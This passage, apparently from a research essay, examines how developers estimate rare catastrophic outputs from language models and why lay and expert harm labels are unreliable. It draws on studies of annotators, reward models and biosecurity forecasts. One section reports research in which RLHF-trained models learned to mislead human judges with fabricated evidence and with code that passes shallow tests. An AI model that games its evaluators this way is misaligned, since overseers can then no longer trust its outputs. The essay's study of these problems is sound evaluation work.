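An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average. The new method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates matter more for safety than the average error because they make a model look safer than it is.

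The last row of the table covers a risk that is easy to overlook. If each prompt *i* receives one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ)

With 100,000 prompts that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, this comes to 63%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

The forecasts extended at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test sets, and the prompts in both sets came from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts in response to what the model does. A line fitted to ten points also depends a good deal on which prompts happened to be in the test.

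### Sampling from a more harmful copy

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a model can calculate that directly. Measuring the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples, which is expensive if such answers are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample *k* answers from the copy and correct for the alteration:

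estimate = (1/*k*) Σ [*P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ)

*P* is the probability that the original model would give answer *x*ᵢ, and *Q* is the probability that the copy would give it. The last term, *h*, is 1 if a judge model classifies the answer as harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 answers were sampled from the original instead, probably none would be harmful.

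The study used 313 harmful requests and five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling generally produced estimates that agreed with those from this brute-force sampling, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

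Brute-force sampling is an imperfect standard for the rarest answers. If ten of 10,000 sampled answers are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also left out requests for which sampling found no harmful answers, so it is weakest for the requests where the method would be most useful.

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. Harmless changes of wording shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt says little about others. To predict the worst case among *n* new prompts, the team used

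*P*(highest probability > τ) = 1 − *F*(τ)^*n*

where *F*(τ) is the share of tested prompts with a probability of τ or less. Predictions from 30% of the rewordings matched the other 70% well. But the split was random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same requests. The formula also can't predict anything above the highest value in the test. There *F*(τ) is 1, and the predicted risk is zero. Going further requires an assumption about the tail, like the straight line that Jones and colleagues use.

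### What the two methods count

Both methods estimate how often outputs meet a criterion, but neither checks whether the criterion captures severity. In their broader test, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as useful if it contained a keyword chosen for the substance. This would count an incorrect procedure that contained the keyword and miss a correct one that used a synonym instead.

Angell and colleagues' judge comes closer to measuring real help, because it is instructed to assess how specific, detailed and correct the answer is. It gives one of five scores, and the team treats the top two as harmful. But the score reflects how fully an answer meets the request, not how much damage the request could do. One request in the set is for help posting ten fake bad reviews of a rival bar, and a complete answer to it counts as 1, the same as complete help with a weapon would.

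More samples can't correct a bad criterion. Importance sampling is unbiased, so its estimate approaches the true frequency of *h* = 1, whatever *h* measures. Suppose a developer sets *h* = 1 for any answer with numbered steps for forging concert tickets. The long answer with the wrong paper and the invented digit rule meets this criterion, but the short, correct answer to the puzzle does not. The developer could estimate precisely how often the model gives useless advice and still learn nothing about the answer that costs the venue $100,000. To write a better criterion, the developer would need someone who can tell which answer works.

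## What non-specialist annotators can and cannot judge

Developers get many of their labels from lay annotators, who are paid raters without specialist training in the text's subject. Lay annotators can usually tell whether a text is insulting or threatening, but not which of two technical answers would work. When they have to guess, they tend to go by how an answer reads, and a scorer trained on their labels can learn to do the same.

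### Insults and instructions

Non-specialist annotators are well placed to judge insults, because an insult does harm through the way ordinary people take it. They are also well placed to judge threats and requests that openly state a harmful aim. They may disagree about sarcasm or slang, but they need only the text and a good command of the language. For example, any of them could recognize the aim of a user who asks outright how to forge concert tickets.

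To judge how dangerous the answers the forger received are, an annotator has to know whether the steps are right, whether any are missing, and how easily he could have found the steps elsewhere. Missing steps are especially hard to notice because there is nothing on the page to check. Even a specialist might have to search the literature to find out what is already public. A lay annotator who read both answers could not tell the real digit rule from the invented one.

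Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a similar difference between easy and hard judgements. Crowdworkers checked chatbot answers for ten kinds of error. Agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused a reasonable request, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is indirect evidence about harm labels, since fewer than 1% of the answers were harmful.

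### Half an hour with a search engine

Looking things up may not help non-specialist annotators much. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, after an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access. People who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later identified as flawed.

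Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If people know the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guess the rest, their expected score is

*k* + 0.25(1 − *k*)

A score of 34% then corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and 65% to knowing 53%.

The questions were meant to be too hard for non-experts, so the gap between non-experts and experts is larger than it would be for ordinary technical text. But few annotators can spend half an hour on each label.

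A newer comparison, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study of novices, deals more closely with catastrophic harm. It used two biology tests that ask people to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Guessing rarely works on such questions, and recognising correct statements is fairly similar to rating a text.

| Test | Novices with the internet | Experts with the internet | Novices with language models |
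|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 22.2% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 31.0% | 41.3% |

An annotator with a language model might therefore do much better, although the developer would then be relying largely on the model's judgement.

Telling annotators to skip anything they are unsure about would still leave many wrong labels. When novices without models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 35% of the time.

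### Confident answers look accurate

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether the tone of an answer affects how accurate it seems. They added hidden instructions that made chatbots answer cautiously or assertively, then asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark factual errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table excludes refusals.

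| Tone of the answers | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers rated the assertive answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, the reverse of the researchers' ranking. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the differences they found between styles could be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing. But the gap between the two groups is too large to be due to chance, at least for the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers reported less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers did.

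Inattention doesn't seem to explain the gap. When an answer belonged to a different question, crowdworkers in an earlier part of the study correctly rated it lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer can be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly form an impression of an answer and let that impression influence every other judgement.

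Experts and crowdworkers also give different reasons for their choices. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared 50 explanations from each group. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and completeness 12 times, while crowdworkers mentioned them 20 and 6 times. Crowdworkers more often cited conciseness and specific detail, which they could judge without knowing the subject. The two groups assessed different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

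Medical advice is a closer parallel to dangerous instructions because errors in it have practical consequences. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians sorted answers from GPT-3, an early language model, into high and low accuracy. Lay participants called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, but also 87% of the low-accuracy ones. They called only 81% of the doctors' own answers valid. The groups of answers did not differ significantly in length or reading difficulty, so those two cues can't explain the result.

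All three studies used models that are now obsolete. Newer models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder for a lay reader to notice.

These results suggest that annotators labeling harm would overrate the forger's long answer, with its confident tone and numbered steps, and underrate the short one. Alarming words probably also raise harm ratings, though none of these experiments tested them.

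### Training a model to win approval

The misleading answers discussed so far were accidental. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that such answers can become more common if a developer trains a model to win people's approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model towards a reward that imitates human ratings.

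In one task, a model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

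The main measure was how often people approved a wrong answer. It covered only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, to keep the comparison fair.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
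| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became more persuasive but hardly more accurate. On the reading task, their wrong answers came with more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. On the programming task, they produced convoluted programs that passed the few tests people tried. The programmers spent slightly longer evaluating these programs than the earlier ones and still made more mistakes.

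When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The models were small by current standards and the time limits were strict, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

A harm scorer can create the same pressure if a developer uses it as a training signal, as OpenAI did with its safety reward. If lay labels have trained the scorer to rate dry technical prose as harmless, training against it could push a model towards giving dangerous answers in that style. This could happen without anyone intending it, and lay annotators who checked the results might report an improvement.

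### How a scorer exaggerates its annotators' habits

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) shows how a small tendency in the labels can become a strong one in a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In a sample of the training data, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

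The usual training method gives each answer a score and derives the chance that people prefer the first answer from the difference:

*P*(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))

A preference of 54.4% corresponds to a score difference of only ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. But if jargon is the only difference the model detects between two answers, it will score the one with jargon higher every time, so a 54.4% preference becomes a 100% preference in the ranking.

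The team tested real reward models by rewriting answers to add one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, the correlation between the features and people's choices was −0.12, while the correlation with a strong reward model's choices was 0.36. So people aren't always swayed by these cues, and a scorer can rely on them much more than its annotators do.

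The team reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% by adding training examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. This helps only with features the developer already knows about.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that people may not notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty paid raters picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained why. In 200 cases, the next page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and the raters missed 91% of these swaps. One rater had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The answer swapped in said that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it for "specific and accurate information".

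A plausible written reason is therefore weak evidence that an annotator judged the content. The original choices may still have had value, since people may trust what a page tells them.

Wu then trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed. With 10% reversed, accuracy on the standard test fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to alert most developers. With half reversed, the labels contained no information, yet the model still tended to favour longer answers. Errors did the most damage on pairs that were hard to tell apart. Reversing the labels on the hardest 30% of pairs changed 40% of one model's preferences, compared with 23% for the easiest 30%. When non-specialists misjudge technical text, their errors are also likely to fall on hard cases.

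### Why more raters can make the same mistake

Developers often collect several labels for each text and take the majority. This works well if raters are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently. If they are usually wrong, it makes matters worse. Suppose that each of five raters underrates a dangerous text with probability 0.7. The chance that at least three of them do so is

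10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

| Chance that one rater underrates the text | Majority of five | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |

With 25 raters, the developer would get the wrong label almost every time, and the raters' broad agreement would make it look reliable.

Real raters don't err independently, because they react to the same wording. If all five always gave the same label, the majority would be wrong 70% of the time, exactly like one rater. Averaging numerical ratings has a similar limit. If each rating has an error variance of σ² and any two raters' errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average of *n* ratings is

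σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

With *r* = 0.5, adding raters can reduce the variance by at most half. If raters underrate dry technical texts by 20 points on average, adding more of them won't correct that bias.

A developer could instead escalate a text if any of the five raters calls it dangerous. In the example, this rule would catch 83% of the dangerous texts. But if each rater also wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts, it would escalate 41% of the harmless ones.

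A more refined method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates how reliable each rater is. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority labels, and uses them to estimate how often each rater gives each label to each type of text. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the results settle. For a yes-or-no label, the raters' votes change the odds that a text is dangerous as follows:

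new odds = old odds × ∏ [*P*(vote | dangerous) / *P*(vote | harmless)]

Suppose one rater flags 90% of dangerous texts and 5% of harmless ones, while four others flag 30% and 10%. If only the first rater flags a text, the odds that it is dangerous rise by a factor of (0.9/0.05) × (0.7/0.9)⁴, or about 6.6. One well-informed rater can therefore outweigh four poor ones. The method can also correct for raters who are careless, too strict or too lenient.

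Flags from a minority of raters can be useful even when the raters are poor. If five raters each flag 30% of dangerous texts and 10% of harmless ones, two flags raise the odds that a text is dangerous by a factor of about 4.2, even though the other three raters judged it harmless.

If each rater flags 30% of dangerous texts and 30% of harmless ones, every vote has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds that a text is dangerous unchanged. Adding raters or weighting their votes differently doesn't help, because none of them can tell the two kinds of text apart.

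The method can also misestimate which raters are well informed, because it relies only on their labels. If four lay raters miss the same dangerous texts, it may treat their shared answer as correct and a specialist's correct flags as false alarms. The standard version assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer, but shared reactions to wording violate that assumption. Wu makes the same point about correction methods for preference data, which can handle random noise but struggle with errors that have a common cause. A developer can anchor the estimates with texts whose true labels are known, but a specialist has to provide those labels for technical content.

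### What rarity does to attention

Even people who would recognise a dangerous text may miss it if they hardly ever see one. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed this effect in 2005 in visual searches, where people look for a target in a picture. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that, in later experiments of this kind, making targets rare raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40% or more.

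A meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications examined why people miss rare targets more often than common ones. People might be worse at telling rare targets from other things (lower sensitivity), or they might demand more evidence before they say "present" (a higher threshold). When targets were rare, the threshold rose sharply, while sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger threshold shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the average.

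Annotators' errors depend on how well they can tell dangerous texts from harmless ones and on how suspicious they must be before they flag a text. Suppose their suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of text, with the same spread but an average 2.5 standard deviations higher for dangerous texts. With a threshold halfway between the averages, they miss 11% of dangerous texts and wrongly flag 11% of harmless ones. Raising the threshold by 0.85 standard deviations reduces the false flags to 2% but increases the misses to 34%. If annotators can't tell the texts apart at all, the two curves coincide, and every threshold flags the same share of both.

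How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A labelling set could therefore contain plenty of harmful text and still leave annotators poorly prepared for one unusual kind of weapon.

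Other experiments found the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a series of coloured dots. As blue dots became rare, people started to call purple dots blue. Likewise, as threatening faces became rare, people started to call other faces threatening. Warnings and payment to resist the effect did not prevent it. In the experiment most like text labelling, which the Harvard Gazette (2018) describes, participants reviewed research proposals as an ethics board would. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject innocuous ones.

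Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. If people learn after each case whether they were right, they find out that targets are rare and start to expect none. Without feedback, they may instead doubt their idea of what a target looks like and broaden it. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that rarity made volunteers more reluctant to report a target only when they received feedback. Without it, the effect disappeared or reversed slightly. Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts in studies with feedback after each case.

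It is uncertain how far these results apply to finding dangerous technical text, which none of the experiments tested. Most used pictures and quick decisions, and few tested a prevalence below 1%, which is still far above that of catastrophic outputs. But annotators who rarely learn the true answer resemble Levari and colleagues' participants, so their idea of "severe" could widen during a long project, and the label could come to include milder cases.

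Developers can reduce annotators' misses by mixing known dangerous texts into the material they review. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in visual search, bursts of common targets with feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms, and that pairing two searchers did not help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested scattering known targets through the task. This also helped, but mostly with the kinds of target that were scattered, so known examples of texts about one weapon might do little to help annotators catch texts about another.

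Reviewing a scorer's alarms in live traffic may be harder than labeling training data. In the earlier example, the scorer raised about 10,500 false alarms for each true one. Reviewers who repeatedly learn that an alarm was false get the kind of feedback that leads people to expect no true alarms. Hiring specialists may not solve this, because Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists in how far their thresholds shifted.

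## How far expert labels help

Hiring biologists, chemists and doctors to label outputs solves part of the problem of relying on lay annotators. Specialists know far more, and with a clear rubric they can agree well. But severity labels depend on predicting how much harm an output would do, and there is much less evidence that specialists can do this.

### What specialists know

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts scored 22.2% on questions from their own specialities, while novices scored 5.1%.

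Their score looks low partly because a partly correct answer earns nothing. If a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability *a*, independently of the others, then

chance of credit = *a*⁵

A score of 22.2% corresponds to judging 74% of individual statements correctly, and 5.1% to judging 55% correctly, barely better than guessing. A virologist should therefore produce much better labels than a lay annotator. But someone who judges 74% of individual steps correctly has only a 5% chance of judging all ten steps of a long answer correctly. The test questions are unusually hard, so that person's chance would be higher on routine laboratory text.

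Language models have overtaken the experts on this test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top-performing virologists by April 2025. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all outperform virologists in their own areas. A specialist grading a current model's answer may therefore know less about the subject than the model does.

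Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The test measures whether people and models can solve laboratory problems. That skill is necessary for judging dangerous instructions but helps little in estimating how many people those instructions could hurt.

### Whether specialists agree

Raw percentages exaggerate agreement when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two experts each flag ten of 1,000 outputs as catastrophic and have only five in common. They agree on 99% of the outputs, mostly because they both pass the harmless ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

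κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is 98.02% in this example. Kappa is therefore only 0.49. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and two mental health experts agreed on 78–87% of counselling dialogues, but kappa was 0.33–0.39.

Experts agree with each other more than lay annotators agree with them. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had experts and crowdworkers rate 200 conversations in which one person supported another. The median kappa was 0.58 between two experts, but 0.33 between the crowd and the middle of three expert ratings. The middle rating is less affected by one expert's quirks, so the crowd's kappa would probably be lower against a single expert. Language models reached 0.60 against the middle rating. These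 ratings concern empathy, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

The experts agreed well on what they could see in the text, such as whether someone had given practical advice (0.77), but poorly on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). Two studies of chatbot safety in mental health show a similar contrast.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses after a 90-minute calibration session. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the reliability of a single rating, was only 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. With one severity label this unreliable and an average severity of 40, the earlier formula for noisy labels would turn a label of 90 into a prediction of about 49.

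The ICC tends to be lower when the responses being rated vary little, and these may have been too similar to produce a high one. One psychiatrist's severity ratings averaged 4.73 on a five-point scale, which left little room for variation. But the psychiatrists also disagreed more about suicide than about attention deficit disorder, and interviews suggested that they had different standards. One first considered whether a response could hurt someone, another whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture.

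The specialists rated severity and likelihood on separate scales with written definitions, yet the two ratings had a correlation of 0.91. They hardly distinguished how bad a harm would be from how likely it was, and a scorer trained on labels like theirs would learn to confuse the two as well.

A developer might hope to fix low agreement by averaging more experts. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

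ρₖ = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Averaging the severity ratings of three psychiatrists raises their reliability to 0.41. Reaching 0.9 would take about 40 psychiatrists. Even then, the average would depend on the mix of standards on the panel, and a different mix could produce a different average.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, obtained much better agreement on a closely related task. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. Their form had 30 items about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The clinicians all worked for one company and received training and feedback, which probably helped too. The rubric also defined in advance what counted as potentially harmful, so the clinicians had less to disagree about.

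Rubrics also work in chemistry and biology. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *FUSE* that three safety experts in those fields reached an ICC of 0.85 when they rated the harm of model answers. But one of them never used the top of the scale, so high agreement across a whole scale can hide disagreement about the worst outputs.

*SciHazard* (2026) reports even higher agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.96 between experts and a committee of language models on 360 scientific queries. Its rubric bases severity on how strictly regulators control the subject and what the user is trying to do with it. Raters who apply the same rubric will agree even if the rubric is wrong, so the result shows that the rubric is clear, not that its severity levels match real harm.

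Some disagreement between experts comes from missing facts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements of medical answers and found that doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases, mostly borderline ones. Differences in how lenient individual doctors were explained only 2.4% of the variance in the labels, so replacing a few strict or lenient doctors would hardly help. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Providing more context would therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because these gaps in context and wording explained only about 3% of the variance.

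### Whether specialists are right about consequences

Experts can agree and still be wrong, so researchers have to check their predictions against events. The best evidence of this kind comes from forecasts of biological risk.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but o3 did so within months of the survey.

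The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

A later survey found the opposite error. Before the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete the three core tasks.

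| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists, who know the most about the work, made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that specialists forecast worse than generalists. It is better evidence that technical knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgement about what other people could do with an answer, which a severity label requires.

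Forecasters underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test and overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. A developer can't correct both errors by shifting the severity of every label in the same direction.

The forecasts of an epidemic are much harder to check. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% if the true annual risk were 0.3%, and 86% if it were 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore hardly help anyone decide which forecast was better. In the later survey, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

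The two surveys' results are also hard to reconcile. By the time of the later survey, AI had met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%, yet the median forecast was still 0.3%. The surveys had somewhat different participants and definitions of an outbreak, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that experts' estimates of how much a capability adds to the risk are not very stable.

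### A classifier trained on expert grades

The strongest case for expert labels comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) worked with professionals such as doctors, therapists and career coaches to build a classifier for harmful advice. They needed it to protect 2,302 people who were about to discuss their health, careers or relationships with a chatbot.

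Nine expert advisers helped write the rubrics, which ran from 0 (insignificant harm) to 4 (severe harm). A language model wrote examples for each level, and two experts independently graded each example. If their grades differed by more than one level, a third expert decided. This produced 6,707 graded examples, most of which the team used to train and test Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

| Model | Harmful or not | Exact level, 0–4 |
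|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 77% | |
| GPT-4o, without training on these grades | 93% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 96% | 70% |

A few thousand expert grades turned a mediocre classifier into a very good one. On the five-level task, most errors were between nearby levels, and the classifier seldom rated insignificant harm as severe or severe harm as insignificant. In the live study, it checked every chatbot message before the participant saw it. The team later reviewed the flagged messages and judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Without the classifier, 22 participants would have received at least one of these.

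The grades were good enough for this even though the experts often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.35 for medical advice and only 0.11 for mental health, so the team discarded grades from experts who agreed little with the others and dropped 423 examples on which the grades varied widely. For the two-way task, they also left out level 2, the middle of the scale. The 96% therefore applies to a set from which the team had removed many of the hard cases. Catastrophic outputs may be the very cases where one specialist notices a danger that the others miss, and discarding dissenting experts could remove the correct label.

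GPT-4o's result also makes it less clear how much the expert grades added. The trained model led by three percentage points, or about 13 of the 440 test examples. Its clearer advantage is cost, because it is much smaller and can check every message cheaply.

*You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety*, by Pareto, the company that recruited the experts, states that participants received no harmful messages. The study doesn't establish this, because the team reviewed only the messages that the classifier flagged and could have missed harmful ones among the rest.

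### Why common harms are easier

Doctors have seen what happens to patients who take the wrong drug or stop taking the right one, so they can base their severity ratings on outcomes. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded potential harm with the World Health Organization's classes, which run from no symptoms to death. A physician panel in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) used a related scale and reached perfect or near-perfect agreement on 84% of its annotations.

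Experts can also learn from their mistakes when outcomes are familiar. A doctor who underestimates a side effect may see the patient again within days, and hospitals can count how often the side effect occurs. Nobody gets such feedback on AI-assisted attacks with mass casualties. An expert has to combine guesses about the user, the materials, the chance of failure and the public response, without later learning which were wrong.

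Suicide lies between these cases. It is familiar to psychiatrists but rare among the people they assess, and it may happen long after the assessment. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. If specialists struggle to predict a rare outcome that their profession has studied for decades, expert estimates of harms with no comparable record deserve even less confidence.

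Rules for combining labels may also need to change. *First, do NOHARM* counted a recommendation as severe only if the experts were unanimous, and otherwise lowered it by one level. This is a reasonable way to avoid exaggerating the errors of medical chatbots. For catastrophic outputs, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, the same rule would let a single mistaken expert lower the label.

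### Few experts and dangerous examples

Only a few people can judge an output about a particular weapon. If virologists struggle with questions in their own specialities, a specialist in a neighbouring field is unlikely to be a good substitute. Amazon's study of CBRN uplift needed four to six experts for each plan.

Some of the people who know most about weapons work for governments and can't discuss what they know. Such an expert may be able to say that an answer is dangerous but not why. The developer then can't check the reasoning or write it into a rubric for others to use.

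A set of accurately labelled catastrophic outputs would also be a serious information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Anyone who stole it would learn which instructions work and which do the most damage, so better labels would make the theft more dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute published its dataset of harmful advice, which lets other researchers check the grades, but a developer couldn't responsibly publish instructions for weapons.

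Pareto found that even for ordinary advice, examples at the two highest levels were the hardest to obtain, because models refused to write them. Experts can label safer substitutes, such as general laboratory problems, but the scorer must then extrapolate from these to catastrophic outputs.

Cost and expert time further limit the number of labels. If an expert takes 15 minutes per label and charges $150 an hour, two labels for each of 6,707 examples would cost about $500,000 and take about 3,350 hours. A large AI company can afford the money, but may have trouble finding the time. The work would take one person about two years full-time, and the few people qualified to do it usually have other jobs.

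### Ratings or comparisons

A developer with so few expert hours can have experts either rate each text on a scale or read two texts and say which is worse. Comparisons work better if experts agree on the order but use the scale differently. In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, annotators' median ratings of harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Averaging over whole categories removes much of the noise, so agreement on the order of single texts would be lower.

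Suppose that expert *j* gives text *i* the rating

*y*ᵢⱼ = *s*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *s* is the text's severity, *b* is the expert's general strictness and *e* is random error. When the same expert compares two texts, *b* cancels out. A developer can get much of this benefit from ratings by subtracting each expert's average, provided that each expert rates enough similar texts. Neither method removes a mistake that depends on the text, such as underrating dry technical prose.

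Ranking 200 texts by comparing every pair takes 19,900 comparisons. An efficient sorting method still needs at least about 1,250, but a knockout tournament can find the worst text with 199, and finding the worst five takes at most about 230. This suits a developer who mainly cares about the top of the ranking, but one wrong answer can eliminate the worst text early, so experts should repeat close or important comparisons. They also need a way to record ties, which *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for child safety, gives its annotators.

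When experts compare two texts, they record which is worse but not by how much. If 95% of them judge text A worse than text B, the usual model for preferences scores A higher by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points. That gap is the same whether A could harm twice as many people as B or a million times as many. Experts must also have the same user in mind, since which text is worse can depend on who is asking.

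A developer can combine the methods by having a panel agree on 15 reference texts, their order of severity and an estimate of the harm from each. An expert can then place a new text in one of the 16 gaps with four comparisons, starting with the middle reference text. The estimates give the ranking a rough scale, and the most difficult discussions are limited to a few texts. The estimates for the worst reference texts would still be forecasts that nobody can check.

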